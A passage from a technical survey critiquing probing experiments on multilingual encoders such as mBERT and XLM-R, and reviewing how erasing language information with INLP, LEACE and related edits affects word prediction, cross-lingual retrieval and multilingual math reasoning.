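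Choenni and Shutova point to exceptions. The mBERT probe was right about the order of subject and verb in 70% of French sentences, although Italian has a different label. In a check with XLM, they also replaced each test language's closest relative in the training set with German. The probe still succeeded in 48 of the 60 tasks it had solved before for the six European test languages, but failed in all three for Marathi.

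That check removes one relative but not the whole branch of the family. French still had Portuguese in the training set, Ukrainian had Czech and Macedonian, and Swedish had German. Marathi was the only language that lost its last close relative and the only one that failed every time. Östling and Kurfalı show how much relatives can help. They built language vectors from lists of about 40 basic words, which contain no information about sentence structure. These vectors predicted the order of object and verb far better when related languages stayed in the training set than when they were excluded.

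Four of the word-order tasks are also practically the same task. They cover the order of subject, object and verb, the order of object and verb, the use of prepositions or postpositions, and a combination of the last two. The random encoder scores 0.462 on each, which is what a probe gets by always giving the most common value when six of the seven test languages share it. The seventh is Marathi, which puts the verb last and uses postpositions. All four probes therefore only need to tell Marathi from six European languages, and their scores can't show which grammatical difference they use, if any.

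### Results by layer

The probes did about equally well at every layer of mBERT and XLM-R, including layer 0. At layer 0, a token's vector does not yet depend on the words around it, so averaging the vectors gives almost the same result whatever the word order. A word-order probe that succeeds there is probably relying on vocabulary.

Probes on LASER and XLM performed best in the first two layers and declined from the third. When Choenni and Shutova let a probe learn how much weight to give each layer, it relied almost entirely on the first layers of these two encoders, but spread its weights more evenly across the layers of mBERT and XLM-R. In plots of the sentence vectors, the languages gradually merged across the layers of LASER and XLM. In mBERT and XLM-R, they grouped by family and then separated again from about layer 10.

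Choenni and Shutova attribute the difference to training. An encoder that learns from translations benefits from representing sentences with the same meaning alike, while one that fills in missing words needs information about which language to use. They conclude that a more universal encoder retains less typological information. The results fit this explanation, but they would also be expected if the probes depended only on language identity, because performance fell in the encoders where the languages merged.

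### Self-neutralizing

Self-neutralizing means subtracting a test language's own centroid before applying the frozen probe. Choenni and Shutova did this only for mBERT and XLM-R, computing each centroid from the language's 10,000 sentences. The next table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across the test languages, in percent.

| Property | mBERT, before | mBERT, after | XLM-R, before | XLM-R, after |
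|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of subject, object and verb (81A) | 100 ± 0 | 57 ± 6 | 100 ± 1 | 53 ± 4 |
| Definite articles (37A) | 96 ± 4 | 40 ± 7 | 100 ± 1 | 41 ± 6 |
| Order of genitive and noun (86A) | 82 ± 37 | 35 ± 4 | 83 ± 36 | 36 ± 1 |
| Order of subject and verb (82A) | 53 ± 47 | 53 ± 2 | 48 ± 45 | 50 ± 8 |
| Position of question particles (92A) | 24 ± 38 | 37 ± 2 | 28 ± 39 | 36 ± 5 |

Choenni and Shutova conclude that the subtraction "successfully removes crucial typological information from the encodings". For question particles, however, accuracy rose. The mBERT probe had been right for every Swedish sentence, no Ukrainian or Polish ones, and about a tenth of the French and Spanish ones. After subtraction, its accuracy was about 37% in each of the five languages. Because the probe had been consistently wrong for most of these languages, making its answers less consistent raised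 its average accuracy. For the order of subject and verb, the standard deviation of mBERT's accuracy across languages dropped from 47 to 2 points, while the average stayed at 53%.

### Why a probe for a language-level property must fail

Consider a linear probe for a property with two values. It computes the score

s(x) = w·x + b

and gives one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Before centering, the average score of language ℓ is w·μ_ℓ + b. After centering, it is

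w·(μ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) + b = b

so every language has the same average score, whatever its word order. If the centered languages also have similar shapes, the frozen probe will answer "verb in the middle" for the same share of sentences in each of them. Call this share q. The probe's accuracy is then q for the six languages with that order and 1 − q for Marathi.

The mBERT results fit this closely. The average over the seven languages is 57%, so q is about 60%, which predicts 40% for Marathi. The actual figure in Choenni and Shutova's cross-neutralizing table is about 43%.

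Retraining a linear probe on the centered vectors would not help. Every sentence of a language has the same label, so the group labeled "verb last" consists of whole languages. Centering gives each language a mean of zero, so this group also has a mean of zero, as does the group labeled "verb in the middle". By the equal-means theorem, no linear probe trained on these vectors can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

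None of this depends on what the encoder represents, so a probe for the first letter of a language's English name would fail too. The collapse shows that the probe relied on differences between the languages' averages, but not that those differences represent word order.

### Missing controls

Self-neutralizing also moves the vectors outside the region the probe was trained on, because subtracting a language's centroid removes what all languages have in common as well as what sets that language apart. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* found that removing the centroids in vision-language models suppresses a background similarity between unrelated items, which suggests that the centroids share a component. If that component is large in mBERT, centering may change the vectors mostly by removing what the languages share.

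Adding the grand mean back would restore the common part. A linear probe would still fail, but possibly on different languages. Another useful control is to subtract only the grand mean from every sentence. This preserves all differences between languages, so any loss of accuracy would come from displacement alone.

A third control is a random shift of the same length as the centroid. It is easy to pass because a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the probe's weights, so the shift typically changes the score only about 1/28 as much as an equally long shift along the weights would. If the random shift doesn't reduce the probe's accuracy, then length alone did not cause the failure, but a shift in a direction unrelated to grammar still could have.

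### Freezing or retraining the probe

Choenni and Shutova kept the probe frozen to test whether the subtraction removes information that the probe relied on. They argue that training and testing on edited vectors would only show "whether the classifier is able to correct for the missing information".

This is a good reason for freezing the probe if the question is what that probe depends on, but a poor one if the question is what the vectors contain. If a new probe can correct for a loss, it must have found the information elsewhere in the same vectors, so the information was never missing. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that the guarantee of an erasure method may cover only certain predictors, such as linear ones. A test with a frozen probe covers just one predictor. Punglia and colleagues found that frozen language probes often failed where retrained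 ones were almost perfect, so a frozen probe can fail even when the information is still there.

For a language-level property, though, even retraining leaves the main question open. A linear probe must fail, so the new probe has to be nonlinear. If it succeeds, it may be separating groups of languages by the spread or shape of their vectors, or by traces that the subtraction added. If it fails, the encoder may still represent the position of the verb in each sentence, because the probe was trained on labels that don't depend on the verb's position in individual sentences. Answering the question requires a property that varies within a language.

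### Cross-neutralizing

Cross-neutralizing means subtracting one language's centroid from the vectors of other languages. Choenni and Shutova reasoned that if mBERT represents word order separately for each language, subtracting the Spanish centroid should harm the probe only on Spanish. If languages with the same word order share a representation, the subtraction should also harm the probe on other languages with Spanish's word order, but not on languages with a different one.

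The results for the order of subject, object and verb seem to confirm the second prediction. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Each figure is an average over the languages with the same word order as the language whose centroid was subtracted.

| Centroid | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −10 | −9 |
| Polish | −28 | −42 |
| French | −38 | −52 |
| Bulgarian | −46 | −57 |
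| Marathi | −57 | −50 |
| Swedish | −62 | −81 |
| Spanish | −73 | −51 |

The change was zero in every case for languages with a different order. But six of the seven test languages have the same order, so Marathi is the only language with a different order for the six European centroids. The averages also seem to include the language that supplied the centroid, since no other test language shares Marathi's value.

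The four nearly identical tasks give a rough idea of how much of this is chance. When Choenni and Shutova subtracted the Swedish centroid from mBERT vectors, the losses on these tasks were 62, 60, 41 and 65 points. If the training labels are as similar as the test labels, these differences come mainly from training a new probe for each task.

In probes for negative words after the verb, subtracting Ukrainian's centroid from mBERT vectors lowered accuracy by 75 points for languages with the same value as Ukrainian and raised it by 66 points for the others. The changes in XLM-R were much smaller, at −13 and +20 points. Choenni and Shutova suggest that removing a language's information sometimes reduces noise and lets the probe detect the right signal.

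### One constant for every sentence

A linear probe allows a simpler explanation. Let μ_c be the centroid that is subtracted. The new score of any sentence is

s(x − μ_c) = w·x + b − w·μ_c = s(x) − w·μ_c

Every score changes by the same constant, whatever the sentence and whatever its language. If m_j is the average score of language j before the subtraction and m_c that of the language supplying the centroid, the new average for language j is

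m_j − m_c + b

Suppose that "verb in the middle" is the positive answer and that Spanish has a strongly positive score. Subtracting the Spanish centroid then lowers all scores. Other languages with positive scores drop toward the boundary or across it, while languages with negative scores move further from it and stay correctly classified. Choenni and Shutova interpret this pattern as joint encoding.

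In the one-number example from the beginning of this topic, Spanish has a centroid of 4 and Hindi one of −2, and the probe outputs "verb in the middle" for values above 1. We can add Russian at 3 and Japanese at −3, with every sentence within 1 of its language's centroid. Subtracting 4 from every sentence moves them all to 1 or below, so the probe always outputs "verb last". It is now wrong about Spanish and Russian and still right about Hindi and Japanese. The first letters of the languages' names divide them the same way, so the experiment would equally suggest that Spanish and Russian jointly encode a late place in the alphabet.

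The argument requires that subtracting a language's centroid move the scores away from the answer for that language. This happens when the origin lies between the two groups along the direction w. If the component common to all the languages put them on the same side of the origin, subtracting any centroid would move the scores the same way, and the probe would sometimes do worse on languages with a different value instead. The zeros for Marathi suggest that the condition held for word order.

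Choenni and Shutova's probes had a hidden layer, so the change in their scores may not have been exactly constant. But linear probes did only slightly worse on the original vectors, so the linear account is a reasonable approximation, and several details of the results support it.

First, the loss varied widely with the choice of centroid. If the six European languages shared one representation of word order, removing it should do similar damage whichever language supplied the centroid. In mBERT, however, the average loss across the six languages ranged from 10 points with the Ukrainian centroid to 73 with the Spanish one. The average would have been 7 points if subtracting the Ukrainian centroid had affected only Ukrainian, which lost about 40 points in self-neutralizing. By Choenni and Shutova's criterion, the Ukrainian result therefore points to separate encoding and the Spanish result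 to joint encoding, for the same property in the same encoder.

A single scale of scores explains both. Subtracting a centroid hurts performance on languages that scored lower than its source, but not on those that scored higher. In the extreme case, every lower language would fall to 0%, every higher one would stay at 100%, and the source itself would lose 40 points. The average losses for the six centroids would then be 7, 23, 40, 57, 73 and 90 points. The observed losses in mBERT were 10, 28, 38, 46, 62 and 73. The XLM-R results are less evenly spaced but also cover a wide range.

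Accuracy also fell further than a simple loss of information would explain. After Choenni and Shutova subtracted the Spanish centroid, the mBERT probe was right for only 27% of the sentences in the languages that share Spanish word order. With two possible answers, a probe that had lost all relevant information would be right about half the time if it guessed evenly. At 27%, the probe was systematically wrong, as a shift across the boundary would cause.

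The gain of 66 points for negative words has a similar explanation. The scores imply that Swedish, Marathi and French have one value and the other four test languages share Ukrainian's value. The mBERT probe was originally right for 96% of Swedish sentences and almost none of the Marathi and French ones, an average of 32% across the three languages. Subtracting Ukrainian's centroid raised this average to about 98%, but accuracy in the other four languages fell from 100% to 25%. The probe was therefore giving the same answer for most sentences in both groups and had not become better at telling them apart.

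### When the probe was wrong about the language

Yes-or-no questions provide an unusual test because the probe misclassified Spanish even before the centroid was subtracted. WALS classifies Spanish as marking these questions by word order, but the probe always predicted "question particle" for it. When Choenni and Shutova subtracted the Spanish centroid, accuracy fell for languages that use question particles, but not for languages that use word order, as Spanish does.

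They infer that the model encodes the value "question particle" for Spanish. The constant shift would produce the same outcome even if the model did not encode this value. Its size and direction depend on the score that the *probe* gives to Spanish, not on the correct label. Subtracting the centroid lowers the score for the answer the probe gave for Spanish, so the languages whose predictions may change are those that received the same answer.

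A control with meaningless labels could separate the two explanations. A researcher would toss a coin for each pair of languages, label both members "heads" or "tails", train a probe on the first members and repeat the cross-neutralizing experiment on the second. This control is needed because a linear probe can separate almost any division of seven centroids in 768 dimensions. If languages with the same coin toss failed together, that pattern alone would not be evidence about typology. A clearly stronger effect for real properties would be evidence for a shared representation.

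### What the positions of languages reflect

The constant shift is only part of the explanation. A probe trained on Hindi can work on Marathi only if both languages lie on the same side of its boundary, so the encoder must place them near each other in some respect. They may be close because of grammar or for some other reason.

In more recent models, several kinds of similarity seem to affect which languages are represented close together. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) computed a vector for each of 19 languages from translations of the same sentences, using a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hindi and Urdu were the closest pair, with a cosine distance of 0.024, although they use different scripts. Catalan and Galician followed at 0.027. But Japanese grouped with Chinese, which shares many of its characters although it is unrelated and has a different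 basic word order. Another group combined Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese. The paper describes the result as a mixture of typological relatedness, script and similarity internal to the model.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the role of word order directly. In Llama and Gemma models, they identified units that respond mainly to one language, then shuffled the words within each sentence. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the units found before and after shuffling often exceeded 0.7, where 1 means identical sets. Writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script reduced the overlap much more, typically to below 0.3.

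They also trained linear probes to predict typological features from these units. The probes did about equally well with units found only in normal text, only in shuffled text, or in both. A model can therefore contain information that predicts a language's typology without deriving it from the order of words in the input. Individual units in a generative model differ from centroids in mBERT, but shuffling would be an easy test for Choenni and Shutova's probes too. If a probe still predicted "verb last" for Hindi sentences with their words in random order, it would not be using the position of the verb.

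### Parts of speech and grammatical relations

In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) extended cross-neutralizing from languages to word classes. They trained probes on vectors from the English encoder RoBERTa and from XLM-R to recognize 17 parts of speech and 36 grammatical relations. Linguists had annotated the English, Italian and Greek texts. Accuracy on the original vectors was between 91% and 98%.

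A centroid was now the average vector of the words the probe had assigned to a category, such as verbs. Starace and colleagues subtracted it from the vectors of words in another category, such as nouns, and measured how often the probe still recognized them. For grammatical relations, where the probe received the vectors of two connected words, they subtracted the centroid only from the dependent word's vector.

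In RoBERTa, subtracting the centroid of auxiliaries such as "has" reduced accuracy on verbs by 53%, relative to the original accuracy. Subtracting the centroid of verbs reduced accuracy on auxiliaries by only 11%. Subtracting the centroid of determiners such as "the" reduced accuracy on nouns by only 2%, although the two often occur together. Across the two tasks, subtracting the centroid of adverbs reduced accuracy on adverbial modifiers by 97%.

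The table shows how three effects in XLM-R varied by language, again as relative changes in percent.

| Centroid and target | English | Italian | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, subtracted from adverbs | −31 | −44 | −40 |
| Verbs, subtracted from adjectives | −26 | −63 | −18 |
| Pronouns, subtracted from subjects | −56 | −5 | −2 |

Starace and colleagues also subtracted English centroids from Italian words of the same class, which lowered accuracy by about 70% on average. They take these results as evidence that XLM-R represents some categories in a form shared across languages and others in a more language-specific way.

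These experiments are more informative than those on typology in one respect, because nouns and verbs occur in every language and the probe cannot label them from the language alone. But with a linear probe, subtraction would still shift every score for a given category by the same constant. Accuracy on verbs falls when the centroid of auxiliaries contributes more to the score for "verb" than to the score for a competing category. This usefully indicates that the probe scores the average auxiliary much like a verb, but it doesn't show that the encoder uses the same information to process both.

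The shift can also explain why the effects differ so much between the two directions. The average auxiliary may raise the score for "verb" by a different amount than the average verb raises the score for "auxiliary", and a shift that causes many errors in a category close to the boundary may cause few in one far from it. Starace and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry may reflect grammar, since auxiliaries modify verbs and not the reverse, but they acknowledge that many pairs follow no clear pattern and that the cause needs further work.

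They subtracted random vectors as a control, which Choenni and Shutova did not do, and found little change in accuracy. As with languages, this is a weak control because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the probe's weights. Every category's centroid also contains the average of all words, so subtracting this average alone would show how much of the damage is unrelated to the category. This might help explain why subtracting the centroids of nouns, verbs and adjectives lowered accuracy on so many other categories.

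Starace and colleagues took the quarter of configurations with the highest original accuracy and chose the layer and pooling method for which self-neutralizing caused the largest relative drop in accuracy. They reasoned that a large drop means the centroid has captured much of the relevant information. The rule also favors settings in which the probe is most sensitive to displacement, so other layers would probably show smaller effects. The patterns were similar but generally weaker in larger versions of both encoders.

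*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) tests for sharing by breaking a language model's activations into separate features. It classifies each feature as monolingual or multilingual, depending on the languages in which the feature responds to a grammatical concept. Removing the most multilingual quarter of the features accounted for most of the damage to probes for these concepts. This is better evidence of sharing than cross-neutralizing, because the features are identified as multilingual before anything is removed, and removing a feature changes each vector according to how active the feature is. However, the damage still only shows what the existing probes rely on, and a probe retrained after the removal might find the same concepts in the remaining features.

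## What changes in multilingual models when language is removed

Other experiments measure a model's output, or how well its vectors work for search, instead of using a probe. In these tests, editing the language part of a vector reliably changes the language of the output. It can also greatly improve search in collections that mix languages. The evidence that it improves reasoning is much weaker.

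### Word prediction and translation in mBERT

In *It's not Greek to mBERT*, Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to split mBERT's last-layer vectors into a language part and a remainder. They trained the language classifiers on words from TED talks in 15 languages and ran 20 rounds, removing up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. They also split the output embeddings, the fixed vectors that mBERT compares with the last-layer vector to score each word piece.

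To check the split, they sorted the vectors into as many clusters as there were languages and scored how well the clusters matched the languages, from 0% to 100%. The score was 80.5% for the original last-layer vectors, 90.4% for the language part alone and 11.4% for the remainder.

They then took 6,000 words in English sentences and counted how many of mBERT's predictions for them were English. The table gives the percentages.

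| Vectors without the language part | First prediction | First 10 | First 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| Output embeddings | 90.6 | 52.0 | 43.7 |
| Last-layer vectors | 90.8 | 48.4 | 40.3 |
| Both | 86.8 | 41.4 | 32.5 |

The first prediction rarely changed language, probably because it was usually the original word, as in all four published examples. Lower-ranked predictions shifted toward translations. For "mother", the Russian, Polish and Greek words for "mother" entered the top ten, while "father", "native" and "mary" dropped out.

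General damage could also make predictions less English, since most of mBERT's vocabulary is not English. Gonen and colleagues had no random-direction control, but they checked whether the predictions kept their meaning. With separate multilingual word vectors, they computed the average cosine similarity between the original word and the top ten predictions. It fell only from 0.471 to 0.438. This suggests that most of the new words were related to the original, though the drop is hard to judge without knowing how similar unrelated words are on this measure.

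A second experiment moved words from one language to another with centroids alone. To translate an English word, Gonen and colleagues took its output embedding x and computed

x′ = x − μ_English + μ_target

After a word's representation was shifted by the difference between the two languages' centroids, the correct translation was the closest word piece 10.5% of the time and among the ten closest 46.3% of the time, across eleven target languages. Without the shift, the figures were 3.6% and 24.4%. The difference between centroids therefore accounts for part of the difference between a word and its translation.

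Prompting mBERT for a translation worked much better than the shift. Given prompts of the form "The word 'dog' in French is:" followed by a masked word, mBERT ranked the correct translation first 44.9% of the time. Gonen and colleagues infer that mBERT stores most translation information nonlinearly. But the shift uses a single output embedding, while the prompt passes through all twelve layers, which may compute the translation from the context. The difference in accuracy therefore doesn't show how the output embeddings store translations.

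### Pushing a prediction toward another language

Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023), in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, replaced the language part with that of another language instead of only removing it. They used AlterRep on the last layer of mBERT and XLM-R. For each pair of languages, they trained several rounds of INLP classifiers and computed

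x′ = x_N + α (r_1 + … + r_m)

Here x_N is what remains after INLP, and r_i is the part of x that the i-th classifier uses, with its sign flipped if needed to point toward the target language. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary INLP. The main experiments used α = 3.

The first experiment paired English with Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Korean. Srinivasan and colleagues hid one word in each test sentence, pushed its vector toward the other language, and compared the probabilities of several words before and after. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each kind of word's probability changed as expected.

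| Word and expected change | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Correct word, less likely | 98 | 99 |
| Random word in the sentence's language, less likely | 93 | 96 |
| Translation of the correct word, more likely | 98 | 92 |
| Random word in the target language, more likely | 98 | 92 |

Random words from a third language served as a control, and their probabilities changed little, so the push did more than disturb the predictions in general. But it raised the probability of random Spanish words as consistently as that of the correct Spanish word. For an English test sentence about a cat that "came to a" hidden word, the most likely words originally included "friend" and "house". After a push toward Spanish, they included "la", "del" and "más", which are common in Spanish but don't fit the sentence.

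A second experiment used factual questions in English, Hindi and Korean, with classifiers trained on sentences that mixed two languages. In XLM-R, the correct answer in the target language became more likely in 95% of cases and a random word did in 86%, so the change somewhat favored the right meaning. In mBERT, both figures were 98%.

The lack of a clear preference for translations is compatible with the results of Gonen and colleagues, who started from the vector of a known word. At a hidden position, the model instead has to predict the word, and the vector there may fit many words besides the correct one. Changing the language would then favor the translations of all these words.

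Srinivasan and colleagues used only 4 rounds of INLP in the first experiment and 16 in the second, so some language information remained. Reducing the language classifier to chance took about 32 rounds, particularly in XLM-R, and by then the word predictions were gibberish. With two languages, 32 rounds remove at most 32 of 768 dimensions, and removing 41 random directions from English BERT had almost no effect on word prediction. The directions INLP found in XLM-R are therefore probably important for predicting words, though perhaps for reasons other than language. Removing 32 random directions from XLM-R and restoring the language labels would help test this.

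Centroids alone can also change the language of XLM-R's predictions. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) reports that adding the difference between two languages' centroids to XLM-R's vectors made more of the predicted tokens come from the second language's vocabulary. Projecting the vectors onto a set of directions fitted to that language increased the number further, so the difference between centroids captures only part of what determines the output language.

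### Search and clustering

Search systems often rank documents by the dot product of their vectors with the query's vector. Suppose the query is a_ℓ + n and a document is a_m + n′, with a language part and a content part each. Their dot product is

a_ℓ·a_m + a_ℓ·n′ + n·a_m + n·n′

If each embedding is the sum of a language part and a content part, the dot product of a query and a document has four terms, and only the product of the two content parts compares their content. For example, suppose the language part is 2 on one axis for Spanish and −2 for Hindi, and content uses other axes, so the two terms that mix language and content are zero. For a Spanish query, a relevant Hindi document with a content score of 3 gets −4 + 3 = −1. An irrelevant Spanish document with a content score of 1 gets 4 + 1 = 5 and ranks higher. Without the language parts, the scores are 3 and 1, and the relevant document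 ranks higher.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) use a similar decomposition in *The Medium Is Not the Message* to explain why LEACE should improve search. They tested LEACE with ten encoders on summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. Each test pooled two languages, with 1,024 pairs of matching summaries and 1,760 others, and the task was to find a summary's counterpart in the other language. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the counterpart ranked first, before and after LEACE.

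| Encoder | German and Italian | German and French | French and Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 17.5 → 82.6 | 30.0 → 85.2 | 83.1 → 98.3 |
| multilingual-e5-base | 12.4 → 74.9 | 17.8 → 74.8 | 82.1 → 97.9 |
| Nomic-v2 | 60.0 → 76.5 | 59.6 → 76.7 | 96.8 → 97.9 |
| MiniLM | 0.3 → 2.3 | 0.8 → 3.0 | 4.0 → 26.0 |

With two languages, LEACE removes one dimension, out of 768 in multilingual-e5-base. That dimension had kept most German and Italian counterparts from ranking first. LEACE can't supply knowledge that an encoder lacks. MiniLM, which is not multilingual, still matched few German and Italian pairs after LEACE.

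The same method can remove a text's source instead of its language. In Fan and colleagues' example of US congressional bills and senators' tweets, some clusters of the original vectors consist mostly of texts from one source. They also sorted bills and newspaper articles into 21 clusters and compared these with 21 policy topics. After they removed the source with LEACE, the clusters matched the topics better for all ten encoders. For the encoder GIST-small, the share of documents that belonged to their cluster's main topic rose from 38.0% to 54.9%.

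A control removed the direction in which the vectors varied most, without using any labels. On court summaries from Wikipedia and the legal website Oyez, it raised the share of counterparts that multilingual-e5-base ranked first from 37.1% to 73.8%, about the same as LEACE (73.7%). It helped several other encoders little or not at all. It also nearly destroyed performance on unrelated legal search tasks, while LEACE left performance almost unchanged. The erasers in those search tests were fitted to sources, so the tests don't show that an eraser fitted to languages would be equally harmless elsewhere.

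Translation mining, the task of finding a sentence's translation in a collection, benefited much less. Fan and colleagues removed language with LEACE in 28 such tasks. Scores changed by less than 0.01 in 15 and rose by more than 0.1 in only three. The dot-product formula partly explains this. If the query is Spanish and every candidate is Hindi, a_ℓ·a_m is the same for all candidates, so removing it can't change their order. In the Swiss test, by contrast, candidates in the query's own language had an advantage that LEACE could remove.

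The benefit also depends on the encoder. *SHIFT* tests a correction for searching multilingual collections with English queries. For each language, it computes the average difference between the vectors of translated documents and those of their English originals, then subtracts some or all of that difference from the vector of each document in that language. Subtracting all of it is the same as subtracting the language's centroid and adding the English one, so the queries need no editing. For multilingual-e5-large, the average ranking score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.633 to 0.737. For bge-m3, another multilingual encoder, it rose only from 0.715 to 0.717. *LANGSAE EDITING* reports better rankings from a different method, which suppresses learned features associated with particular languages. The gains were largest for languages with distinctive scripts.

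### What a change in retrieval can and cannot show

Better retrieval after erasure does not show that the encoder relied on language identity to represent meaning. Erasure happens after the last layer, so it leaves the encoder's computation unchanged and affects only the comparison between finished vectors. A dot product includes every dimension, whether or not it is relevant to the search, so removing an irrelevant one can improve the ranking even if no layer of the encoder used it.

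Search encoders such as multilingual-e5-large complicate this slightly, because they are trained to produce vectors whose similarity is the intended output. Better retrieval after language is removed shows that this output depended on language, and that the dependence caused errors. To test whether the encoder also needs language identity to represent a text's meaning, researchers would have to remove it at an earlier layer.

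An unchanged score after language is removed doesn't show that the encoder doesn't use language identity. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026), LEACE reduced a language classifier to chance but changed retrieval by at most 1.5 points, about as little as removing the same number of random directions. The encoder could still have used the language earlier, for example to determine whether "gift" means a present, as in English, or poison, as in German. Removing the language from the final vector wouldn't undo that choice.

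The score may also be unable to reflect the change, for example when all candidates share a language. Or it may depend on nonlinear information that LEACE does not remove.

### Mathematics in the wrong language

In models that generate text, researchers can edit the vectors partway through the network and then read the resulting answer. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* reports a test in which InternVL3.5-14B described images in Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. Moving the vectors in a middle layer toward the English centroid by only 0.3% of their length switched every answer to English. These English answers still mentioned about 54% of the objects in the images.

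Moving the vectors back in later layers restored the requested language in 70% to 100% of answers, but the share of objects mentioned fell from 52% to 8%. An answer in the right language may therefore have lost much of its content. Moving the vectors back in a later layer does not undo the effects of the earlier shift.

In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed that language information interferes with reasoning. They computed the mean vector of each of eleven languages, found the directions that distinguish these means, and weakened the hidden states' components along those directions in the middle layers. In the upper layers, they strengthened these components again so that the model would keep answering in the language of the question. Average accuracy on the grade-school problems in MGSM rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points in all ten models they tested. Stronger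 removal made the models switch to English.

Punglia and colleagues tested 37 versions of this edit on Qwen2.5-7B. The standard version reduced the language component by 30% in layers 10 to 19 and increased it by 30% in layers 20 to 27. Besides accuracy, they measured fidelity, the share of answers in the language of the problem, and joint accuracy, the share of answers that are both correct and in that language. The table gives percentages for the unedited model and for the edits with the highest accuracy and the highest joint accuracy.

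| Edit | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80 | 99.82 | 62.62 |
| Ten directions, half the standard strength | 65.75 | 80.58 | 53.82 |
| One direction, standard strength | 64.47 | 99.31 | 64.22 |

Of the 37 edits, 12 improved accuracy, but only three improved joint accuracy, which requires an answer to be both correct and in the right language. The edit that raised accuracy most lowered joint accuracy, because about 12% of the answers it produced were correct but in the wrong language. The largest gain in joint accuracy was 1.60 points, but Punglia and colleagues selected that edit using the same 250 problems on which they report the gain, so it needs confirmation on new ones. None of the 37 edits used a random direction as a control.

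A limit on answer length may also have favored answers in English. The model could write at most 512 tokens, and without any edit, 78.8% of its Telugu answers and 36.8% of its Bengali ones reached that limit. Telugu text can require many more tokens than the same text in English. Yamamoto and colleagues report that for one set of exam questions, Llama3.1-8B needed an average of 83 tokens in English and 601 in Telugu. If Qwen2.5-7B has a similar imbalance, switching to English could raise accuracy simply by letting the model finish its answers.

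As Punglia and colleagues point out, these results don't refute those of Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues tuned the strength of the edit separately for each language, and fidelity in their version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 79.75% to 84.44%. Such tuning can produce some improvement by chance if the same problems are used both to choose the settings and to report the results.

### Changing the prompt instead of the vectors

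Punglia and colleagues also tested whether they could get similar accuracy gains without editing any vectors. Each MGSM prompt contained eight worked examples, the problem, and a short cue for the answer. They left the problem in its original language but replaced the examples and the cue with English or Chinese versions. The table shows some of the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over nine languages other than English and Chinese.

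| Model | Language of examples and cue | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | +1.78 | −64.71 | −40.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chinese | +3.42 | −95.45 | −58.22 |
| R1-Distill-7B | English | +1.07 | −22.49 | −6.71 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | English | +6.53 | −76.76 | −55.73 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Chinese | −0.27 | −72.76 | −52.76 |

Some of the accuracy gains in the prompt experiment are as large as those from editing vectors. Translating the problem into English as well raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 27 points, far more than any edit did. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an edit removed interference from language, since the edit may only have led the model to answer in a language it handles better. The prompt experiment doesn't prove that the edits work this way, but it shows why accuracy has to be considered together with fidelity.

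A model can benefit from English examples without answering in English. When Punglia and colleagues gave GLM-Z1-9B English examples and explicitly asked it to answer in the language of the problem, its joint accuracy was 72.49% in one run and 72.04% in another, up from about 15% without the request. Examples in the original language gave 70.44% and 73.78%, so neither approach was clearly better.

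### Editing meaning while keeping the language

Yamamoto and colleagues kept the language part instead of weakening it, and edited the rest. Their method, CAROT, uses LEACE to split each token's vector h into a language-agnostic part E(h) and a language part h − E(h). Given a question in Korean, for example, CAROT runs the model on both the question and its English translation, and matches tokens with similar language-agnostic parts. It then replaces the Korean language-agnostic parts with weighted averages of the matching English ones, adds back the Korean language parts, and runs the rest of the model from that layer.

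The next table gives accuracy in percent, with fidelity in brackets. GMMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and the KLAR questions test knowledge about continents. The mean-difference edit moves every vector from its language's mean toward the English mean.

| Edit | Llama3.1-8B, GMMLU | Llama3.1-8B, KLAR | gemma3-4b, KLAR | Qwen3-4B, KLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 (93.5) | 68.4 (94.7) | 67.5 (92.7) | 56.8 (93.7) |
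| Mean difference | 43.8 (93.0) | 69.6 (94.5) | 67.9 (92.8) | 59.1 (93.9) |
| Method of Zhao and colleagues | 43.7 (93.8) | 69.5 (94.6) | 67.2 (92.0) | 59.2 (93.9) |
| CAROT | 49.8 (93.1) | 73.3 (93.8) | 75.8 (96.4) | 68.0 (90.4) |
| CAROT without LEACE | 55.7 (91.3) | 73.6 (92.5) | 67.9 (92.5) | 60.4 (92.2) |

CAROT improved accuracy by up to 11.2 points, usually with little loss of fidelity. The last row shows whether the split into language and meaning helped. CAROT was more accurate with LEACE in nine of the twelve combinations of three models and four tasks, but Llama3.1-8B was 5.9 points more accurate on GMMLU without LEACE.

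The evidence that the split protects the output language is weaker. Without LEACE, fidelity was lower in five of the twelve cases and higher in seven, four for Qwen3-4B and three for gemma3-4b. In gemma3-4b, however, accuracy without LEACE was almost the same as with no edit, so the edit probably changed little. In Llama3.1-8B, where the edit had a clear effect on most tasks, fidelity was 1.3 to 2.8 points lower without LEACE on all four tasks.

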